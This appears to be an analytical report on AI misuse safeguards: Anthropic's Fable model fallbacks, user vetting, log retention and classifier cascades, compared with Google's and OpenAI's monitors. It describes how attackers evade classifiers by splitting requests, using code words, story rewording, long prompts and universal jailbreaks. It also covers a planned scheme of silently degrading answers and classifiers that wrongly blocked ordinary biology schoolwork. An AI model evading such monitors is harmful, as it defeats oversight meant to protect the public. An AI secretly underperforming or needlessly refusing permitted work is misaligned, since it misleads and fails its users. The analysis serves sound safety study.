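Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what users see when a classifier fires. The system reruns the request on an Opus model, displays a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. Companies that use Fable through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, the response stops and gives the reason. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else in the model's input, so a user can lose access to Fable because of text that someone else wrote.

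If every session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, the upper limit of Anthropic's launch figure, a person with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one fallback that month. In practice, a virologist might see fallbacks in most sessions and a novelist in none, so the average is a poor guide for either.

Mowshowitz defended the trade in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so users who complained about getting Opus 5% of the time should have compared Fable with getting Opus all the time. The argument is persuasive if the release depended on safeguards this broad. The reduction in September suggests that some of the breadth was unnecessary, though the reduction took Anthropic almost three months.

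Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the difference between their test scores is another measure of how much fallback reduces performance for users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards running. On a test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Some of those interventions may have been correct, so the gaps don't measure false positives alone.

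#### How much protection a fallback gives

A fallback takes away only the difference in ability between the two models. In the November tests that Mowshowitz quotes, teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on demanding projects, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, and the equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If these estimates carry over to misuse, switching an attacker from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would remove only about half of the help. Opus's own safeguards may also block the request, but changing the model isn't enough by itself in a subject where the weaker model is already dangerous.

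The choice of fallback model matters as much as whether to use one. Anthropic sends biology requests from Fable 5 and 5.1 to Opus 5, but sends offensive cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. This may be because Opus 5 succeeded with the Firefox exploits. On Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, and the company concluded that Fable gave no uplift over that model. If a developer always fell back to its second-best model, the protection would weaken with each upgrade. Refusal is better for requests that have almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, because it also removes the weaker model's help.

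#### The dispute over undisclosed limits

Fable 5 originally had a fourth restricted subject, the development of frontier AI models. Instead of handling it like the other three, Anthropic planned to have Fable keep answering, but less well, without telling users. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced the passage from the original system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic's possible methods included rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations as it worked, and adding a small set of retrained weights. The company said recent models could speed up their own development, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests.

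Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that Anthropic might not like. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones, but called the hidden limits the damaging part. Anthropic soon backed down, which Willison attributes to widespread outrage among researchers. In its revised system card, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a fallback to an Opus model.

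A serious argument for secrecy is that a visible block shows an attacker which wording failed, so they can try another. In Anthropic's own robustness test, an attacking model can make 400 calls, receives notice when a classifier has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. Training and testing classifiers against such attackers reduces but doesn't eliminate the value of this feedback.

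Hidden limits also do more damage than visible ones when a developer applies them to the wrong person. An engineer who gets a deliberately poor answer can't distinguish it from an ordinary mistake and may spend days looking for the fault. The engineer also can't appeal, so the developer loses the complaints it needs to find false positives. Researchers who compare models could unknowingly publish misleading results. Meanwhile, a determined competitor could detect the limits by giving the same problems to several models. A visible fallback is therefore better for most subjects.

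Anthropic now discourages probing by charging for some blocked requests. When the classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier-model development block a request before Fable has produced any output, the customer still pays for the input. At $10 per million input tokens, a blocked conversation of 100,000 tokens could cost up to $1, and a thousand such attempts up to $1,000. Customers also pay when a classifier blocks a harmless request by mistake, so Anthropic charges only in the subjects where its false positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for cyber requests that it blocks before any output.

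### Who can have the safeguards lifted

Anthropic lifts its safeguards one subject at a time. The partners who got Mythos 5 in June could use it for cybersecurity, while the biologists due to follow would still be subject to the cyber safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which enrolled its first participants in September in partnership with the US government, works the same way. Someone wrongly admitted to it would get help with biology but not with breaking into networks. The Cyber Verification Program at first covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, but by November it included Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

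These checks have to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type that they are testing a client's network with permission. A developer that relied on the model to judge such claims would have little protection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. At least some of OpenAI's scheme is open to individuals. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and then applying to Anthropic's programme. One person's account doesn't show how often independent applicants succeed.

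Identity checks exclude some people whose work is legitimate. In September, a hospital security team outside the United States couldn't get Mythos 5.1, no matter how good its credentials were or how often criminals attacked the hospital. Freelance researchers may have no employer to vouch for them, and students may not yet have a project that fits the application form. Some researchers who study governments or criminal groups have good reasons not to reveal their identity. A developer could accept other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reporting software flaws or a recommendation from someone it has already vetted. It could also start new members with narrower permissions and widen them over time.

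Another option is to restrict the task instead of vetting the user. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers. They benefit from the stronger model's ability to find flaws, but they can't use it for whatever they like. This approach helps many more defenders than a vetting programme can, but volunteers who maintain open-source software are unlikely to have an enterprise contract.

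### Records, insiders and stolen accounts

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Suppose a developer vets 1,000 organisations with 50 users each, and thieves steal one login in 10,000 every month. They would get five trusted logins a month, however carefully the developer had vetted the organisations. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated enterprise logins, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

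This was one reason Anthropic began keeping 30 days of Mythos-class traffic in June. Under this rule, the criminals described earlier, who used a stolen access key for about three weeks, would have left a complete record, though a slower operation would not. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The rule still caused trouble for companies with strict confidentiality duties. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the research firm Forrester, warned that it overrode any zero-retention agreement a company had negotiated, with no way to opt out.

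Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to solve this. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen logins and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and pass any flags to the customer. The service is free, though the customer's cloud provider charges for storage.

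The arrangement works well for stolen accounts, because the company is the victim and wants to find the thief. It works less well when the misuse comes from inside the company. An employee who misuses the model may work in the team that receives the flags, and a company that is itself misusing the model has no reason to act on them. A developer could reduce the risk from employees by requiring flags to go to two separate teams. To address misuse by the company itself, the developer could ask the company to report how it resolved each serious flag, without sharing the underlying text, and withdraw access if the reports stopped.

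Large companies strongly influenced this design. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial industry group, whose roster includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked on the details with Anthropic for months. Independent researchers changed Anthropic's policy on hidden limits, but only by protesting after the release. A developer could involve them earlier by paying a few to test proposed rules on their own work.

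Until the new system is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero retention can keep it on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may therefore have no history to search for some of the users with the loosest cyber blocks, whose records are the most needed. Vetting makes this less risky, but it doesn't help after a theft. When a developer lifts a block for a trusted user, it would do better to move the safeguard compute to offline monitoring of that user's account than to save it.

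### How the companies' tiers compare

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra vary by model, subject and user, as Anthropic's do, but OpenAI mainly responds to high-risk answers by blocking them. Google DeepMind's safety policy sets protection by the model's capability.

| Company | What varies | How protection changes | Evidence it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model | Stricter classifiers for the Mythos class than for Opus | Capability tests, and a judgement of how close the next threshold is |
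| Anthropic | Subject | Fallback for offensive cyber work, biology research, distillation and some frontier-model development | Tests of skill, and whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Anthropic | User | Verification programmes relax the safeguards in one subject | Private vetting of applicants |
| OpenAI | Model | New monitoring for Astra, and the previous generation's safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Ratings against its own thresholds, supported for Astra by AISI's cyber tests |
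| OpenAI | Subject | A second check for messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity | A fast classifier's reading of the topic |
| OpenAI | User | Fewer restrictions for vetted partners, and a stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts | Private vetting, and its assessment of each account |
| Google DeepMind | Model | Deployment safeguards once a model passes a weapons threshold | Expected harm compared with a world without generative AI |

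The evidence is strongest for tiers based on the model, because outsiders such as AISI can repeat the tests. Only the developer sees the applications and account histories behind user tiers, so the evidence for those is weakest. A developer could make user tiers easier to judge by publishing how many people apply, how many it accepts from each country and type of employer, and how many accounts it later suspends.

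All these tiers also depend on companies choosing to keep them. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises Anthropic for initially withholding Mythos but notes that little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same. It cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated High for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards that critics said the rating required. Company policies can be ambiguous enough to allow that, so a developer that wants others to trust its tiers should state, before it has a model to sell, exactly which safeguards each rating requires.

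## Building a classifier cascade

A stricter tier needs classifiers that catch more misuse, and a developer can practically run them on all its traffic only if most requests use very little compute. Anthropic's paper on its second-generation Constitutional Classifiers explains in unusual detail how the company did this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested four designs, each meant to fix a weakness in the one before or reduce its compute use, and paid people to attack all four. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published cascades that differ mainly in what the low-compute check looks for and when the higher-compute one takes over.

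### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic begins with a constitution, a written set of rules on what the classifiers for a subject should allow and block. In chemistry, for example, Anthropic wants Claude to help with college homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Language models then use these rules to write harmless and harmful prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who used an early version of this training data, explain that it also includes prompts in other languages, in ciphers and inside jailbreak templates, so classifiers can learn to recognise disguised requests.

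In the first generation, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. Together they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests, although bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak.

Further testing showed that checking the prompt and the answer separately was a weakness. Some attackers scattered a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless without the question. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive much worse help, but the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the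 model's performance less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer alongside it, in batches, as the model writes. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But the design used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers, because a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 now read the answers instead of a smaller model.

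### A small classifier in front of a large one

To reduce that cost, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The large one was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the small one was an internal model that cost about a third as much to run. The small classifier screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to the large classifier. It could flag far more exchanges than a classifier working alone, because a user whose request it escalated by mistake still got an answer if the large classifier found nothing wrong. The researchers set its threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, which also escalated about 10% of ordinary traffic.

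If running the large classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost of the cascade is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43,

or 43% of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that cost. Escalating less traffic would therefore save little, since the cost would still be 0.33 with no escalation at all. To save much more, the researchers needed a cheaper way to screen everything.

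### The probe

They used a linear probe, the weighted sum of activations introduced earlier. After each token *t*, the probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, *ψₜ*, and calculates

*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*, and *pₜ* = σ(*zₜ*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*zₜ*)).

The weights *W* and the constant *b* come from training. The sigmoid function σ turns the score *zₜ* into a probability of harm. A score of zero means 50%, and a positive score means harm is more likely than not.

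#### Smoothing the scores

A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text. The researchers therefore averaged each score with the 15 before it:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*)/16.

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4 and nothing happens. If ten tokens score 3 and six score −2, the average is about 1.1, which indicates harm. Averaging over many more tokens, or not averaging at all, made the probe worse. In deployment, Anthropic uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so the server stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

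#### Weighting the most suspicious tokens

Training a live probe is difficult because each training label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph about fermentation, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. The shared paragraph is labeled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% probability of harm.

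The researchers avoided this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe currently finds most suspicious. The training loss for an exchange with label *y* is

*L* = Σ *wₜ* × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄ₜ*)), where *wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the correct label. The sum in the weight's denominator runs over every position *s* that training uses in the exchange. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, determines how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A token with an average score of 2 then gets about 148 times the weight of a token with a score of −3. The fermentation paragraph in the conversation about a weapon therefore hardly affects training, and the probe can correctly treat it as harmless.

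In a harmless conversation, the same rule concentrates the penalty on any passage that the probe wrongly rates as very likely to be harmful. This suits a live classifier, because one false positive cuts off the rest of the answer. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

The researchers tested the finished probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak earlier systems. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It did worse when it used fewer of the model's layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is one reason not to let it block requests by itself. The test also used stored attacks, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

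#### Combining the scores

The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers of different sizes did. Anthropic's final system therefore keeps the probe's score after it escalates an exchange, and combines it with the classifier's:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25 and the answer goes through, so the classifier has corrected a false positive. If the classifier gives 0.5, the result is about 1.3 and the system blocks the answer. On the stored attacks, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also beat a combination of the two separate classifiers, which uses more compute. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison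 on the same attacks they used for testing, which probably inflates the combinations' results slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, so the cascade uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. This is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 43%, which matches the saving that the paper reports. The developer could instead use the saved compute for more protection by letting the probe escalate 43% of exchanges, which would take the same compute as the earlier cascade.

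### What the attackers found

For each design, the researchers gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that would make the guarded model answer all of them. For each question, a language model turned an unguarded model's answers into a checklist. An answer that a participant obtained counted as harmful if it covered at least half as much of the checklist as the unguarded model's answer did. A strategy that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

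| Design | Model it guarded | Compute overhead (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities and queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
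| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute totals for both cascades imply that running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything would use about 64 units on the table's scale. The older exchange classifier uses 2.3 times as much, but the paper reports a threefold difference. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the cascades.

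The vulnerability rates are based on very few successful attacks. One success in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the first design's rate. If the final design were as vulnerable as the first, testers would find at most one vulnerability in that many queries roughly 15% of the time. The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is stronger. Across the last three designs, which all read the whole exchange, attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for the original pair. Chance would produce a result this good only about 4% of the time. That figure is optimistic because it treats queries as independent, when one skilled attacker may send thousands.

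The designs also guarded different models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But they also changed the rules before testing the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with checklists, made access easier, and moved rewards from partial attacks towards universal ones. Better guidance should have helped attackers, while the smaller rewards for partial attacks may have discouraged some from submitting strategies that worked on only six or seven questions. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

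No participant found a strategy that answered all eight questions in enough detail on either cascade. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, after a great deal of effort and with automated tools. The bounty results therefore made that cascade look stronger than it was, and they may do the same for the final design.

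#### Attacks on the cheap stage

An attacker who fools a cascade's weaker classifier never has to get past the stronger one. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, cascades sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone because, of the requests it would have flagged, the weaker classifier let through more harmless ones than harmful ones. That advantage could disappear once attackers start targeting the weaker classifier.

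Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal activations is much harder than manipulating its answers. The low vulnerability rate is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the final design also combined the probe with a classifier. A developer could test the claim directly by rewarding attackers just for keeping a harmful exchange below the escalation threshold.

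### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their cascade uses two thresholds:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- Between the thresholds, a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.
- At or above the higher threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful without asking the language model.

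Anthropic's system sends every suspicious exchange to its classifier, while Google's uses the language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. When misuse is rare, few prompts score above the higher threshold, so skipping the language model for them saves little compute. Skipping it also leaves the probe's highest-scoring flags unchecked, which may not suit a subject where false positives do a lot of damage.

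When the language model decided about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. The paper reports that the cascade costs a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Flash, but if all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much. Either the prompts sent to Flash are about a quarter of the average length, or the reported cost is for a different setting, in which Flash reads only about 2% of prompts. The error bars are wide, and many of the settings are statistically indistinguishable.

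#### Long prompts

A programmer may paste several entire codebases into one prompt, and an attacker can hide a request among them. Kramár and colleagues tested this with prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Most of their probes had trained only on short prompts, and several failed badly:

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
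| Linear probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same kind of probe, using only the highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe that also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

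Averaging over the whole prompt fails because it dilutes the signal. If 500 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they make up less than 0.06% of the tokens averaged. Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false positives more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one such score. Averaging over a short window, much like Anthropic's smoothing, is a compromise between the two.

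Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. A developer might accept that cost only for a high-stakes subject.

#### Attackers who adapt

The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another language model had reworded as part of a story, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker responds to the defence, and cite research arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible. Their probes check only what goes into the model, so if a disguised request gets past them, nothing checks the answer. Google's results show that a cascade can match a language model's accuracy with much less compute, but the language model itself was poor at catching reworded attacks.

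### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's cascade escalates messages by topic. The version described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) escalates content about biology to a reasoning model, which places it in a taxonomy of biological threats to decide whether the user may see it. The taxonomy has separate categories for work on weapons, high-risk dual-use help such as modifying a virus, and general explanations. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer.

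OpenAI set the topic filter's threshold for a recall (the share of relevant material caught) of at least 95%. In tests, the filter caught 96.0% of biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. For every 100 biology messages, the reasoning monitor would receive about 130 messages, 34 of them about something else. If biology made up 3% of traffic, the filter would escalate about 3.9% of all traffic, less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated. Handling a subject as common as programming this way would take much more compute.

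The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of harmful content, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. Its test was harder than the filter's because it included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

The recall of a whole cascade is the share of harmful content that the first check escalates, multiplied by the share of that content that the final check catches. With OpenAI's two figures, that would be 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. This is only an illustration, since the figures come from different test sets, but it explains why OpenAI prefers a first check that escalates too much. The final check can correct false positives from the first, but it can't recover harmful content that the first check missed.

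A topic filter and a suspicion probe also fail in different ways. A cleverly worded virology question may get past the probe, but it is still about viruses, so OpenAI's filter will probably escalate it. To get past the filter, an attacker has to hide the subject, for instance with code words.

#### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the generation before GPT-6 Astra and gives results for the complete cascade, by then extended to cybersecurity. On deliberately difficult test sets, recall was as follows:

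| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but if it means that the system caught either the prompt or the answer, checking both helped much less in cybersecurity. If the two cyber checks made mistakes independently, together they would catch about 95% of attacks, but they caught only 80.6%, barely more than the answer check alone. Most cyberattacks that escaped one check must then have escaped the other too, so a third check of the same kind might add little.

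Whether 80.6% is enough depends on how many harmful steps an attacker needs. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn will soon give up. If each step independently had a 19.4% chance of getting through, five in a row would succeed about 0.03% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the same trick works at every step.

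AISI, the British institute that later tested Astra, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some allowed long agent tasks such as developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI had given AISI far more than a real attacker would get, including the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

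The separate monitor is still useful when the model's own training fails. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that without external safeguards, Sol occasionally gave out potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. SecureBio notes that the best performers on its test correctly refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining training with external safeguards.

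### Where the stakes enter the design

None of these cascades covers every subject. Anthropic's four designs covered only weapons of mass destruction, and Google's experiments covered mainly cyberattacks. Each new subject needs its own rules, training examples and attack tests, so deciding which subjects get a classifier creates more work than any of the other decisions. High stakes are the main reason to add a classifier, but they don't guarantee that it will work well. Harmful cyber requests closely resemble useful defensive ones and even ordinary programming requests, which may explain why OpenAI's recall is lower for cyber than for biology.

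The choice can also depend on the model. OpenAI put its new activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not on the cheaper Luna, although it rated all three High for both biology and cybersecurity. On Sol and Terra it also runs two kinds of topic filter and escalates a message if either flags it. This should catch more harmful messages, and most of the extra compute goes to the additional messages that the reasoning monitor has to read. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it deployed its first model rated High in cybersecurity.

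#### The escalation threshold

Once a subject has a classifier, a developer can increase protection by escalating more traffic or by using a stronger final check. Suppose the probe escalates 90% of attacks on a high-stakes subject and the final check catches 95% of those, for an overall recall of 85.5%. The probe escalates 5.5% of all traffic in the subject. The developer is willing to increase the compute for this subject from 0.055 to 0.20 units per request, and has two options:

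| Change | Attacks escalated | Share of those caught | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Escalate 20% of traffic | 98% | 95% | 93.1% |
| Use a final check that costs 3.6 times as much | 90% | 99% | 89.1% |

Here, lowering the threshold is better because the probe missed more attacks than the final check did. If the probe escalated 99% of attacks and the final check caught only 80%, a stronger final check would help more. A developer needs to measure the two stages separately on known attacks before deciding which one to improve.

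The example assumes that the final check is just as good at catching the newly escalated attacks, which probably isn't true in a system like Anthropic's, because the probe's low score still makes up 55% of the combined score. If the probe's score is −2, the classifier's score has to be above 2.4 to bring the combined score above zero. For a high-stakes subject, a developer that escalates more traffic may also have to lower the final threshold or give the classifier more weight, and either change can block more harmless requests.

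#### The final check

The final check could be much stronger without exceeding the compute budget. If it used five times as much compute as the Haiku classifier and read 5.5% of traffic, the total would be about 0.28 units, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. But a more expensive model isn't necessarily more accurate. In Google's experiments, cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than those with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost. Sending more cases to the language model helped only up to a point, and then increased the error rate.

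A final check can also give different users different levels of protection without retraining if it sorts content into categories instead of producing a single score. Under the trusted-access plan OpenAI described in 2025, a vetted biology laboratory would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block help with weapons.

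## Choosing when to block, given false alarms

A cascade can screen every request with about 1% extra compute. Harmful requests are so rare that most flags are mistakes, so the legitimate work a developer blocks can easily cost more than the small amount of extra hardware.

In this hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 5,000 requests, or 0.05%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final cascade in production. Even if the flags include all 100 harmful requests, the other 4,900 are false positives, so 98% of the flags are wrong. For half the flags to be right, the developer would have to reduce false positives to 100, or one in every 100,000 requests.

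If each request costs 5 cents to serve, a 1% overhead costs the developer $5,000. If each false positive costs a user $10 in lost time, false positives cost users $49,000 in total. False positives cost more than the overhead if each one costs a user more than about a dollar.

Small tests can't measure error rates this low. Anthropic reported that an early classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of them with no false positives in a test on a few hundred artificial prompts. If 300 of those prompts were harmless, the result is compatible with a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 false positives in 10 million requests.

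### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *D* the expected damage from answering a harmful request, and *L* the loss from refusing a legitimate one. In the earlier formula for stakes, *D* is the uplift multiplied by the harm from each success. Answering costs *pD* on average and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*L*, so the developer should block when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*L* + *D*).

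Since *p* is usually tiny, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the developer should block when the probability of harm times its cost exceeds the cost of refusing a legitimate user. With *L* at $10, the threshold falls quickly as the stakes rise:

| Damage from answering a harmful request | Block when the probability of harm is above | Harmless requests worth blocking to stop one harmful one |
|---|---|---|
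| $1,000 | 1% | 100 |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| $1 million | 0.001% | 100,000 |

A classifier is therefore not necessarily too strict if 98% of the requests it flags are harmless. The average flagged request in the example has a 2% chance of being harmful, so blocking it is worthwhile if the damage would exceed $490. But the developer should set the threshold based on the least suspicious request the classifier would block, which may be much less likely to be harmful than the average.

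In the last row, the threshold equals the share of harmful requests in the whole example, so a developer that could learn nothing from the text would do about as well blocking everything as answering everything. Something similar can happen within a single subject if the stakes are very high and the classifier can't yet separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones.

The rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A developer can check how often requests with a given score turn out to be harmful, but it will have few confirmed cases to learn from. Attackers also reword their requests until the score falls, so a low score is less reassuring after several blocked attempts. *L* also varies a great deal. A student can usually wait for an answer, but a hospital trying to remove an intruder from its network may lose far more than $10 if its request is blocked.

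### The safety margin

The threshold rule helps explain why Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. When the stakes are high, even a small chance of harm can justify a block. These requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made especially wide for Fable 5.

The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous requests score at least 60, and the developer blocks everything from 30 upwards. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points lets through requests that would normally score below 50, none of which are dangerous. If the developer blocked only from 60 upwards, the same jailbreak would let through dangerous requests that normally score below 80. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 60 points would get dangerous requests past either threshold.

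Anthropic considered the June bypass of Fable 5 minor, but responded with a classifier that blocked more harmless work. If a developer widens the safety margin each time someone gets into it, it will keep blocking more harmless work in response to attacks that the margin was supposed to make unimportant. In June, Anthropic had little choice, because the government had restricted the model.

A developer can widen the margin and still interrupt fewer people. Anthropic chose a wider cyber margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet it still expected cyber interventions to fall by the 60% mentioned earlier. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also described that fall as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. It had blocked some searches for software flaws on purpose, so allowing them changed the rules without making the classifier more accurate.

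### The August 2026 biology update

Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked almost a whole subject. In June, seconds0 published a small, unsigned test with 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard set of academic exams. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is too small to show that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but it shows that the classifier was blocking ordinary schoolwork.

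Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. For that update, Anthropic added detailed descriptions of permitted uses to the classifier's constitution, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data from the revised rules. After the update, users could expect help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

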